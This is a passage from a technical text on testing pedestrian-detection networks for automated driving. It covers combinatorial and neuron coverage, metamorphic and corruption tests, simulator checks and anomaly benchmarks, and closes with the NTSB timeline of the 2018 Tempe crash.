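Suppose the model has three factors with three values each: weather (dry, light rain, fog), light (full daylight, low sun, dusk) and occlusion (the pedestrian is fully visible, half hidden or mostly hidden). There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible cases. There are also 27 pairs of values, nine for each of the three pairs of factors. Each test case contains three pairs, so at least nine cases are necessary, and nine are enough. Each cell of this table, together with its row and column, is one test case:

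| | Full daylight | Low sun | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Fully visible | Half hidden | Mostly hidden |
| Light rain | Half hidden | Mostly hidden | Fully visible |
| Fog | Mostly hidden | Fully visible | Half hidden |

The table combines each weather condition with each light condition once, and each degree of occlusion appears once in every row and column. The nine cases therefore cover all 27 pairs but only 9 of the 27 triples. One missing triple is a mostly hidden pedestrian in light rain at dusk. The set contains a mostly hidden pedestrian in light rain, another at dusk, and a fully visible one in light rain at dusk. A network could detect all three and still miss a pedestrian when rain, dusk and occlusion occur together. Engineers could rearrange the table to include this triple, but any nine cases leave out 18 others.

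For larger models, the saving is enormous:

| Domain model | Possible combinations | Cases for pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Child crossing at a junction | 9,216 | 21 |
| Road network | 1.8 × 10¹² | 420 |
| Pedestrian's appearance | 4.2 × 10²² | 189 |
| Road network with one pedestrian | 7.6 × 10³⁴ | not reported |

The first two rows come from Gladisch and colleagues, and the others from the review by Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues. The road model has 15 factors, such as road type, elevation, lane width and the colour of lane markings, so each test case covers 105 pairs. The pedestrian model has far more combinations than the road model but needs fewer cases. The two factors with the most values set a lower limit on the number of cases, because every value of one must appear with every value of the other. Many factors with few values therefore need fewer cases than a few factors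 with many values.

Gladisch and colleagues also compared this method with random selection. In the child-crossing model, 21 randomly drawn cases missed about 28 of some 320 pairs on average, 50 cases missed about three, and 100 cases usually missed none. Random selection thus needed roughly five times as many cases. Finding every pair in images from real roads could take far more, because conditions that are rare on the road need not be rare in the model. A pair that occurs in 0.1% of road images would take about 3,000 images to find.

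Covering every combination of three values in the same model takes 73 test cases, compared with 210 for four values and 544 for five. Whether covering pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide for the network to fail. Studies of conventional software, including medical and spacecraft systems, found that one factor or a pair of factors caused many of the errors. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown the method to be as effective for computer vision.

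One example suggests that testing every pair of factor values can be insufficient. ICCV Daily (2023), a conference magazine, reports that a search method called PromptAttack found a systematic error in an image classifier on small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The factors here are size, colour, vehicle type, viewing direction and background. If each had five values, 25 well-chosen cases could cover all pairs but would include only 0.8% of the 3,125 five-way combinations. But the error may not depend on all five factors, and a single example does not show how common such errors are.

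### Measuring the coverage of existing images

Engineers can also start with images they already have and calculate how many pairs are present. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents a software toolbox that includes such a measure, k-projection coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations of values from k factors that occur in the data.

Their example has five factors: weather (cloudy, rainy, sunny), time (day, night), lane (inner, outer), curvature (straight, left, right) and road surface (dry, wet). These give 72 complete combinations. Six photographs of the same place on a motorway near Munich, each with a different combination, therefore cover 6/72, or 8.3%. For pairs, the total is the sum of the products of the numbers of values:

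6 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 57

The six photographs contain 32 of these pairs, so their 2-projection coverage is 32/57, or 56%. The software then suggests photographing the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night. This image would add seven pairs and raise coverage to 39/57, or 68%.

The suggestion makes sense because all six photographs show the same stretch of road, and its single curvature accounts for 18 of the 25 missing pairs. More photographs from that spot could add at most seven pairs, however varied the weather. Engineers can also tell the software to exclude impossible cases, such as sunshine at night. They should then remove the excluded pairs from the total, or the set can never reach 100%.

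Basic projection coverage counts a pair as covered after one image. Cheng and others also developed a quantitative version that lets engineers require a minimum number of images, so that important conditions receive more. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) groups projection coverage with the Bosch method. It also describes a lane detection study that ranked the factors by importance and then generated combinations of the key ones.

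Gladisch and colleagues analysed public data sets without weather tags by using the available labels. They treated each object class in Cityscapes as a factor with two values, present or absent, and counted a class as present if it filled at least 50 pixels. The 34 classes give 2,244 pairs of values, such as "car present, bicycle absent". Thirteen well-chosen images would cover all of them. The 2,307 training images in the analysis covered 89.8%, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. A newer driving data set with 10,557 images and 38 classes reached 96.4%.

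Some gaps in Cityscapes matter little. Three labels, including the one for visible parts of the recording car, had the same value in every image, so the software listed images with the opposite value as missing. But the validation images also contained no tunnels, which is a serious gap if the ODD includes tunnels. Neither percentage shows whether rain or darkness is missing, because the object classes do not cover them.

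### Coverage objectives for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning that calls for test data to cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. The guidance does not specify in detail how to measure either property. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have proposed methods for measuring both in neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. These networks receive a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's relative altitude, so engineers do not have to translate images into factors first.

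Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, published in August, put the checks in a fixed order:

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals and check that every interval contains at least one sample.
2. If it does, compare the distribution of the data with a target distribution for that input.
3. Only when the data are representative, check whether all required combinations of inputs are present.

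They check representativeness first because new data added to correct the frequencies would also change which combinations are present. Filling a coverage gap can also distort the frequencies. Adding 30 images of rain with low sun to set A would fill its gap but raise that condition's share from 0% to 7%, far above the true 0.1%, and the engineers would have to return to the second step. They can avoid repeating the steps by keeping the additional images in a separate coverage set.

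For the second step, the study uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the target share of interval x and Q(x) its share in the data, the divergence is:

D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and the study rates values below 0.15 as good or excellent. Set B would fail this step, with a divergence of 0.49 for weather and 0.27 for light. Set A would pass, because its shares of rain and low sun are each almost exactly right. Only the third step would show that the two never occur together.

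The study also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions. It rejected even an input whose distribution closely matched the target. The test's statistic, χ², grows with the number of samples n even if the mismatch stays the same, and the data contained 1.97 million rows. The researchers therefore replaced it with Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ²/n), and rated values below 0.20 as good or excellent.

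They applied both measures to existing simulations of a vertical and a horizontal avoidance system:

| System and input | Intervals filled (%) | Divergence | Cramér's V | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 89.65 | 1.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | 64.35 | 1.55 | 0.24 | No |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
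| Horizontal: distance to other aircraft | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Horizontal: bearing | 99.41 | 1.12 | 0.28 | No |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95.29 | 1.16 | 0.56 | No |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100 | 0.002 | 0.006 | Yes |

Four of the eight inputs meet both conditions. The data for relative altitude are nearly complete but not representative. They fill almost 90% of the intervals but cluster around zero, while the target distribution is much broader. The mismatch may be due to the target, which the researchers chose from expert knowledge and assumptions. They acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes.

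The published values of V also do not fit the formula. For time to closest approach in the vertical system, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of at most about 3. A chi-squared test with 100 intervals would easily accept that, but the study reports a rejection. One explanation is that the calculation also divided by the square root of one less than the number of intervals, or about 10. Without that extra division, the distance to the other aircraft would have a V of about 0.21 and would narrowly fail.

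The August study does not carry out the third step. The same group had described it in April, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). There they divided the five inputs of the vertical system into intervals, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this number in three stages:

- They ignored the network's previous advice and fixed the other aircraft's vertical rate, which left 192,000 combinations.
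- They excluded altitudes too far apart for a collision in the remaining time. With ten seconds left and a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, for example, only differences of up to about 630 feet matter.
- They excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

The simulations covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%, even though this data set also had 1.97 million rows. The simulations were not designed for coverage, and most rows repeated combinations found in other rows. The useful result is the list of missing combinations, which engineers can use to create new simulations.

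The group's claim that the exclusions discard no safety-relevant combination is doubtful. An aircraft that is below another and descending is safe only as long as the network does not output advice to climb, so a test should check for that. The previous advice is also an input to the network, so a fault that appears only after certain advice could go unnoticed. Similarly, if engineers excluded pedestrians walking away from the road, they could not discover whether the network misclassifies some of them as walking towards the road.

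The function may also be unsafe in a combination that the test set covers. Stefani and colleagues cite a software engineering model in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault changes the program's internal state, and the change reaches the output. Covering a combination meets only the first of these requirements.

### Coverage inside the network

Another approach starts from the network. In ordinary software, testers measure which lines or branches of the code their tests have run. A neural network runs nearly the same calculations for every image, so this measure would be close to 100% after a single test. Researchers therefore looked at the network's neurons, which each compute a number, called an activation, from the numbers in earlier layers.

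Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and one image activates the first and second while another activates the second and third. Coverage is 100%, although the two images produce only two of the eight possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. Stricter versions divide the range of each neuron's activations during training into sections and count how many the tests reach, or check whether the tests produce activations outside that range.

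Even a test set that is too small can satisfy the simple measure. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Sun and others with 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits. After the researchers gave inactive neurons random values between 0 and 0.1, the 25 images reached full coverage.

The measure also depends on what counts as a neuron. Many vision networks apply the same filter at every position in the image, and engineers can count that filter once or once per position. Abrecht and others found in 2020 that such choices can change the number of elements to cover by several orders of magnitude. They also noted that generating tests to increase coverage may work no better than standard image alterations.

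A more serious doubt is whether higher coverage reveals more faults. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues report that researchers had mostly evaluated these measures by how well they guided the search for adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to mislead a network. Even for this task, Abrecht and colleagues found no evidence that the measures beat existing search methods. Other experiments they cite suggest that the measures may be ineffective at finding faults on natural images. They still think neuron coverage can help spot problems with a test set, for example when its images never fully activate the network's input layer.

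The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* cites later coverage methods that select particular neurons or follow critical paths through the network, and work that uses neuron coverage to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Other researchers look at where a network places whole images in a "feature space", using the activations in one of its last layers as each image's coordinates. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. Mani and colleagues check whether a test set has equal numbers of images from each class and how many lie near the centre of a class or near the boundary between two. When they chose new test images by these criteria, the accuracy of some well-known classifiers fell by more than 70%.

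The criteria favour images on which the network has low confidence, so its accuracy should be lower on the new set. This makes the fall weaker evidence than it seems. The new set is therefore closer to a corner-case set for this one network than to a sample of what it will encounter.

A separate generative model can also supply the space to cover. It learns to represent each image as a short list of numbers, the image's position in a "latent space", and to produce an image from such a list. Engineers can divide the range of each number into intervals and apply combinatorial testing to the intervals. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues mention early results suggesting that this kind of coverage may give better feedback than neuron coverage. *CIT4DNN* uses the method to generate diverse and rare test images.

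Latent spaces do not require anyone to list factors by hand, but their dimensions have no predefined meaning, so an engineer who finds an empty region cannot tell from it whether to look for fog, cyclists or children. The model also learns only from its training images, so a test set could cover the whole latent space without containing a wheelchair user.

### One abstract case, many images

A domain model describes each case in words, and one description, such as "a child, half hidden, in fog with low sun", fits countless images with different streets, clothes and backgrounds. Suppose the network misses the child in 20% of them. A single test image then has an 80% chance of showing no miss. With ten independent images, that chance is still 11%, and with 30 it is about 0.1%. A pairwise set with one image per case can therefore be complete and still fail to reveal a serious weakness in a condition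 it covers.

More images help only if they vary in the properties that the model leaves open. Thirty pictures of the same child in front of the same wall would repeat one case thirty times. Engineers could fix the listed values and choose the street, background and clothing at random for each image. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) argue that covering all potential real-world situations is infeasible, and that engineers must limit the test data while adequately covering critical inputs. They were inspired by defect-based software testing.

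Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues concede that the network may also divide images differently from the engineer, and Stefani and colleagues make the same point about their own method. A network can place inputs with different meanings close together and similar inputs far apart, so a test set that covers all the listed conditions may still cover the network's internal representation unevenly.

Test results can show signs of such a mismatch. If the network misses 2% of half-hidden pedestrians at dusk on one street and 20% on another, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the model of driving conditions probably lacks a factor that matters. Engineers can then study the errors to identify the factor and add it.

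Gladisch and colleagues measured how many new test cases such an addition requires. They added road friction, with four values, to their road model after generating its 420 cases. All the old cases had normal friction, so their pairwise coverage fell from 100% to about 95%. Another 63 cases restored full coverage. In ten further experiments, they assumed that friction had varied at random in the old cases. Nine of these experiments required no new cases, and the other required one.

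## Controlled experiments: altered, simulated and unfamiliar images

When a network misses more pedestrians on one street than on another, engineers can usually only guess at the cause because the streets differ in so many ways. In a controlled test set, engineers change one factor and keep the rest of the scene fixed, so they can attribute a change in the output to that factor.

Comparing two versions of the same scene also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the pedestrian network misses 20 of 1,000 people in ordinary images and 35 in darkened copies. If the two sets of images showed different people, the difference of 15 would be about twice its standard error, which is fairly weak evidence. But because they show the same people, engineers can match the results and find that the network misses 18 people in both versions, 17 only in the darkened copies and 2 only in the originals.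 Only the 19 people whose results changed contribute to the uncertainty, and the difference is about 3.5 times its standard error.

This result applies only to images darkened by the software. At real dusk, the camera also uses a longer exposure, the image contains more noise and cars have their lights on.

### Building a robustness set

For the example ODD of city streets by day without heavy rain, the work has four steps:

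1. Choose the base images. Engineers take labelled images from many streets, none of which influenced the network. They include people whom the network misses as well as people it finds. If they kept only the people it finds, recall would start at 100%, and even a harmless alteration could only lower it.
2. Choose the alterations and their strengths. These should match changes that the camera can encounter in the ODD, such as a lower sun, light rain or a slightly tilted mounting. Heavy rain does not belong in this set. Somebody then looks at the strongest alterations to confirm that the pedestrians are still visible.
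3. Transform the labels. Darkening leaves the boxes where they are, while a shift moves them. Rotation is harder. If a box of 40 by 100 pixels turns by 10 degrees, the upright box around it measures about 57 by 105 pixels, which is looser than the box a labeller would draw around the tilted person. Artificial fog can hide distant people completely, and engineers then have to remove their labels.
4. Score the change. Engineers run the network on both versions of each image, count the people lost and gained for each alteration and strength, and compare the losses with a limit that they set in advance.

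### Metamorphic tests

Step 4 can also work without labels, if the engineers know how the two outputs should be related. Let f be the network, x an image and T an alteration. Invariance means that the output stays the same:

f(T(x)) = f(x)

Equivariance requires:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

An object detector's output should stay the same when the image is brightened slightly (invariance), but its boxes should move to the mirrored positions when the image is mirrored (equivariance). In an image 1,920 pixels wide, for example, a box spanning pixels 300 to 340 should move to pixels 1,580 to 1,620. The mirroring test would be wrong for a network that reads traffic signs, because a mirrored "keep left" sign means "keep right".

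Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with a program p that adds two numbers. A tester can check that p(a, b) equals p(a, 0) + p(b, 0) without knowing the correct sum. Their tool, *DeepTest*, applies this approach to driving. They used it to test three networks that turn camera images into a steering angle and had done well in a competition run by Udacity, an online education company.

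DeepTest alters images in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shift, scale, shear, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It can also combine alterations, using neuron coverage to guide the search. The steering angle should stay roughly the same, but a car can tolerate small differences, so Tian and colleagues set a limit:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the labelled angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The factor λ sets the tolerance. Because the rule uses the label rather than the network's output for the original image, it can report a violation on an image that the network got wrong before the alteration.

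The choice of λ largely determines how many errors the tool reports:

| λ | Errors with fog | Errors with rain | Errors with simple alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

A tight limit causes false alarms over harmless differences, while a loose limit lets dangerous ones pass. Tian and colleagues set λ to 5. On their scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, this allows a network with an MSE of 0.06 an error of almost 14 degrees, more than half the maximum steering angle in the data.

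At this setting, the tool reported 6,339 errors, including 820 from the guided search. The researchers inspected them by hand and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. Since they inspected only reported errors, nobody knows how many violations the test missed. The errors were also unevenly spread across the three networks, one of which accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448 errors with fog.

The simple alterations produced few errors partly because DeepTest left out any that changed a network's average error by more than a set amount. It did this because it rotated images by up to 30 degrees, far more than a camera fixed to a car would normally tilt, and the correct steering angle for such an image is unclear. This filter removes unreasonable tests, but it would also remove a reasonable alteration that the network handles badly on most images.

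Tian and colleagues then retrained one network with some of the foggy and rainy images. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. However, they had randomly split the images from a single recording between training and testing, so many test images probably had a near-duplicate in the training data.

### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of alterations to a public data set, so that researchers can compare many networks. The usual list has 15 corruptions, each at several levels of severity. They include several kinds of noise and blur, as well as snow, frost, fog, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast.

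*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Its main measure is a network's worst score across all corruptions at severity 3, so good results in snow can't hide a failure in fog. Most of its analysis uses ADE20K and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, but it also runs the segmentation tests on Cityscapes.

Scores on clean images predict scores on corrupted ones fairly well. The paper reports a strong correlation for detectors. For segmentation, it reports "some correlation" in the discussion but a strong one in the summary table. But no detector had a high worst-case score, and some kinds of motion blur and fog made the detectors fail almost completely. Networks based on transformers, a design that relates distant parts of an image to each other, were generally more robust than convolutional networks, which apply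 small filters across the image.

Even when scores on clean and corrupted images are strongly correlated, many networks can rank differently on the two. If the correlation were 0.8 and the scores followed a normal distribution, about one pair of networks in five would change places. The detector DDQ-DETR handled corruption relatively well with a large backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, but very poorly with a smaller one, ResNet-50. A safety case also needs the size of the score drop for one particular network, which a ranking does not show.

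The researchers also checked whether artificial corruption resembles real bad weather by testing Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC, a set of similar street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Networks that did well on average across the artificial corruptions also did well on ACDC. Scores on artificial snow alone correlated strongly with scores on ACDC, but scores on artificial fog and brightness correlated weakly. The paper goes too far in concluding that researchers no longer need to record such conditions. Its evidence supports using artificial corruption to compare networks, but scores on artificial and real images can be strongly correlated even if one is always much lower than the other. The comparison also appears to use ACDC as a whole, so it does not show whether a network that handles artificial fog will handle real fog.

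*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) tests three well-known segmentation networks on corrupted Cityscapes images. Mild corruption reduced the performance of all three moderately, and severe corruption reduced it substantially. The study also found that errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can increase substantially even when segmentation gets only moderately worse. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a robustness result for one task holds for another. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of segmentation models that accept instructions in words, reports that their performance falls by 21–32% at night.

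### Vision foundation models

A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a very broad collection of images, which developers then adapt to many tasks. Some evidence suggests that this broad training might make the models less sensitive to weather and light. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk and motion blur, without changing the street layout. They tested planners, which are programs that turn camera images directly into a path for the car, and found that existing ones often did much worse in the new styles. When the researchers replaced the planners' image processing with DINOv3, a foundation model whose parameters they left unchanged, performance stayed consistent.

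The generator could move or erase a person while redrawing the scene, an error that simple darkening does not introduce. Wang and colleagues describe the geometric changes as negligible, but a safety test would need to check every pedestrian. The benchmark also keeps the human driver's original path as the reference in every style, which is questionable for testing a planner because a careful driver would slow down in heavy snow. A perception function does not have this problem, since a pedestrian needs the same bounding box in any weather.

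*U-SEG* (2026) reports less favourable results for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. DINOv2 had done very well in the BRAVO challenge, a competition that included bad weather and unfamiliar objects. In *U-SEG*'s experiments on uncertainty, however, other backbones often did as well or better. On Cityscapes, DINOv2 did worse than the much older ResNet-50 in ordinary segmentation, and several attempts to improve it failed. It did better than ResNet-50 on the more varied ADE20K, so the researchers attribute the Cityscapes result to that dataset's lack of diversity. The advantage of a foundation model thus seems to depend on the data that developers use to adapt it, so they have to test the adapted network.

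Rankings can change in these experiments too. *REOBench* (2025) tests foundation models on satellite images. The detector with the best score on clean images performed much worse on corrupted ones, and the study reports that a different model was the most robust.

### Adversarial alterations

An adversarial alteration is a small change that an algorithm computes to make a particular network fail. One common method calculates how each pixel affects the loss, changes every pixel slightly to increase the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds a limit, and repeats. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses 20 repetitions. One of its limits allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. Almost all the segmentation networks failed completely under this attack.

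When the limit was instead on the total size of the change across the image, networks with better clean scores also resisted attacks better. For detectors, the paper finds at most a weak relation between clean scores and resistance to attack, and no relation between resistance to attack and resistance to ordinary corruption. Engineers therefore cannot use a corruption test in place of an adversarial test, or the reverse.

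A successful attack proves that a harmful image exists close to an ordinary one, but not that a camera would ever record it, since rain and dust do not set each pixel to its worst value. The images are also specific to the network whose parameters the algorithm used. Engineers who reuse them to compare networks introduce the same bias as a test set made from one network's misses. For a fair comparison, they have to run the attack again on each network.

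### Changing one property in a simulator

Image-processing software can darken a street, but turning a pedestrian around or moving her two metres to the left is easier in a simulator. *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* (Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila, 2021) reports the experiments behind Gannamaneni's article for the Lamarr Institute, a German research institute for machine learning. The researchers used CARLA, the simulator also used for A-Eye, and added a sensor that records which digital figure appears in each image. They trained a segmentation network five times on 7,394 simulated images and then built special test sets.

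The first set contains 2,046 images of one figure, which the researchers placed 10 to 35 metres ahead and from 6 metres left to 7 metres right. As expected, IoU was higher for nearby pedestrians, but it also differed between left and right, falling when the figure stood 6 or 7 metres to the right. The researchers suggest this is because the figure was standing on grass there, while most pedestrians in the training data were on pavements or crossings.

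In the second set, the researchers kept the position the same and changed the figure, using 20 adults and six children in 181 images. The scores varied considerably, and the number of training examples did not explain the differences. One figure scored about as well as another that was much more common in the training data, while a child scored lower than an adult that was equally common. When the researchers repeated the test with night scenes, which the training data did not include, every figure's score dropped, and the children's fell below 5%.

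These night results show that an average can hide a large failure, but they do not establish that the network has a problem with children as such. Replacing one figure with another changes height, clothes and skin colour together. CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults, and Gannamaneni and colleagues think that size explains most of the difference. Size also affects the IoU directly. If the network's outline of a person is two pixels too small on every side, the IoU is 86% for a shape of 40 by 100 pixels but only 74% for one of 20 by 50 pixels. A better comparison would place a child at 12 metres and an adult at 24 metres, where they have about the same height in the image.

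*VLADriveBench* (2026) isolates each cause more carefully. It uses CARLA scenes with exactly one critical feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, to test driving models that output their reasoning as text. It also includes empty roads to show what the models do when there is nothing to react to.

Engineers can also use an algorithm to search for failures. In his dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, Bernhard (2024) connected the detector YOLOv5 to a simulated emergency brake. He derived the scenarios from the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Each scenario has variables such as the weather, the time of day and the pedestrian's appearance. Bernhard compared random and pairwise selection with adaptive strategies, which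 use earlier results to choose the next scenario. Each strategy had 1,000 runs. One adaptive strategy fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict which new scenarios will be difficult.

He concludes that the search finds failures efficiently and that retraining the network on images of those failures makes it more robust. Because the search changes several variables together, engineers cannot tell from a failed run alone what caused the failure. They can start from that run and change one variable at a time until the failure disappears. The proportion of failed runs has no meaning outside the experiment, since a better search algorithm would raise it.

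### Checking a simulator against real images

Gannamaneni and colleagues trained and tested their network in CARLA. This avoids any difference in appearance between training and test images but provides no evidence about real pedestrians. A manufacturer would want to test a network trained on real images, and that network might fail in CARLA only because the graphics look artificial.

A simulator can mislead engineers in two ways. The network may fail on a simulated scene when it would handle the real one, and this false alarm wastes development time. It may also handle a simulated scene when it would fail on the real one, and this missed violation can become false evidence in a safety case.

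Engineers can measure both by recording real scenes, rebuilding them in the simulator and comparing the results person by person. Comparing only the averages is not enough. A network might miss 40 of 200 people in the real images and 40 of the same 200 in the simulated ones. The miss rates are identical, but if the errors are unrelated, only about 8 people will be missed in both. Of the remaining misses, about 32 in the simulated images are false alarms and about 32 in the real images are missed violations.

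Researchers have several partial solutions. Rosenzweig and others, cited by Gannamaneni and colleagues, generate images from a scene's labels and use the resulting pairs to test networks trained on real data. *CARLA2Real* (2024) presents a tool that makes CARLA's images look more realistic and saves each frame before and after the change, so that researchers can measure how much the graphics matter. More realistic images do not prove that a network will respond as it would to real ones, because it may react to details that people do not notice. Bernhard's closing chapter uses a checkerboard pattern to check the geometry of a simulated camera. Such a check can confirm that a pedestrian has the right size and position in the image, but not that the network reacts to simulated clothes or fog as it would to real ones.

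### Unfamiliar objects

Engineers use out-of-distribution images to check whether the network's output indicates uncertainty. The negative tests in WildDash mostly use images that are unsuitable as a whole. Road-anomaly benchmarks instead show ordinary roads with an unfamiliar object, and the system has to mark the object's pixels. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains that researchers also treat this task as uncertainty estimation, because the usual methods rely on a network's probabilities or confidence.

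A method gives every pixel an anomaly score. In the simplest one, maximum softmax, the score is high when the network's most probable class still has a low probability. Researchers then calculate three measures:

- average precision (AP), calculated as for boxes but over pixels, with anomalous pixels as the ones to find;
- FPR95, the share of normal pixels that the method marks by mistake when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous pixels;
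- AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

RoadAnomaly is a set of 60 images with objects that belong to none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) gives a ranking that includes these results:

| Method | AP (%), higher is better | FPR95 (%), lower is better |
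|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO | 95.21 | 2.11 |
| RbA | 90.28 | 4.92 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.70 | 13.45 |
| InternImage-L, without extra training | 50.02 | 61.55 |
| SynBoost | 41.83 | 59.72 |

The best methods have nearly solved this set, and 60 images are too few to conclude much from the difference between the top two. The results come from methods designed to find anomalies, so they do not show that the uncertainty of an ordinary pedestrian detector is equally informative. Researchers still use the set. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) compares methods on RoadAnomaly, two sets from the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark and two from Fishyscapes.

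The two Fishyscapes sets allow a comparison of artificial and real anomalies. In Static, researchers inserted unfamiliar objects into street images by computer, while Lost & Found has real objects on real roads. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.26% for its own method on Static and 93.12% on Lost & Found. Older methods are less consistent. One of them, SML, scores higher than maximum softmax on the artificial anomalies (66.72% against 26.77%) but lower on the real ones (22.74% against 40.34%). The methods may build on different networks, which would confound the comparison, but the reversal is still a reason not to choose a method by its results on inserted objects alone.

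Many of these differences barely show in AUROC. On Lost & Found, OoDDINO and an earlier method, DenseHybrid, have AUROCs of 99.42% and 99.01%, but APs of 93.12% and 69.79%. Normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, so a small rise in the share of normal pixels marked as anomalous hardly changes AUROC but can greatly lower precision.

The choice of objects also limits what these sets can test. According to the survey, Fishyscapes excludes images from Lost & Found in which the anomaly was a child or a bicycle. This is reasonable for a test of unfamiliar objects, because Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. But a good score then provides no evidence about how a network handles an unusual-looking child, whom a pedestrian network must detect and not just mark as strange.

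### Unknown frequencies

Engineers cannot reweight these scores to estimate how often the network will fail in the field, because they do not know how often each condition occurs there. Fog of severity 3, for example, is a software setting and not a visibility in metres, so nobody can look up how much driving takes place in it. Adversarial images have no natural frequency. The positions in the CARLA test are not typical either, since the researchers placed the figure on roads and grass as readily as on pavements.

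The proportion of marked pixels that are actually anomalous depends on how common anomalies are. At its threshold on RoadAnomaly, OoDDINO finds 95% of anomalous pixels and wrongly marks 2.11% of normal ones. At those rates, 83% of the marked pixels would be anomalous if anomalies filled 10% of all pixels, but only 4% would be if they filled 0.1%. In the second case, a car that braked for every mark would usually brake unnecessarily. Most frames from an ordinary drive contain no unfamiliar object, so engineers have to measure the rate of false marks on ordinary recordings before they can decide how the car should react to a mark.

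## Field evidence: accidents, recalls and fleet recordings

Cars on public roads encounter situations that nobody staged, simulated or listed in advance. After a collision, investigators can obtain the vehicle's recordings and publish the output of its perception function in the seconds before. They rarely publish which test sets the developers used, so a failure on the road does not prove that a particular kind of test was missing.

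### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. These conditions were within the limits Uber had set for its tests, which allowed speeds up to 45 mph on urban roads by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if the software had never changed, that many trips without such a crash would only have supported a crash rate below about 1 in 17,000 trips.

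The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the system's output:

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
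| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked an object until the crash but never classified it as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. A test of single images would count each wrong class as a separate error but miss the changes between frames, which contributed much to the failure. Tests of stability over time, such as TS7 in the Bosch review, check for such changes.

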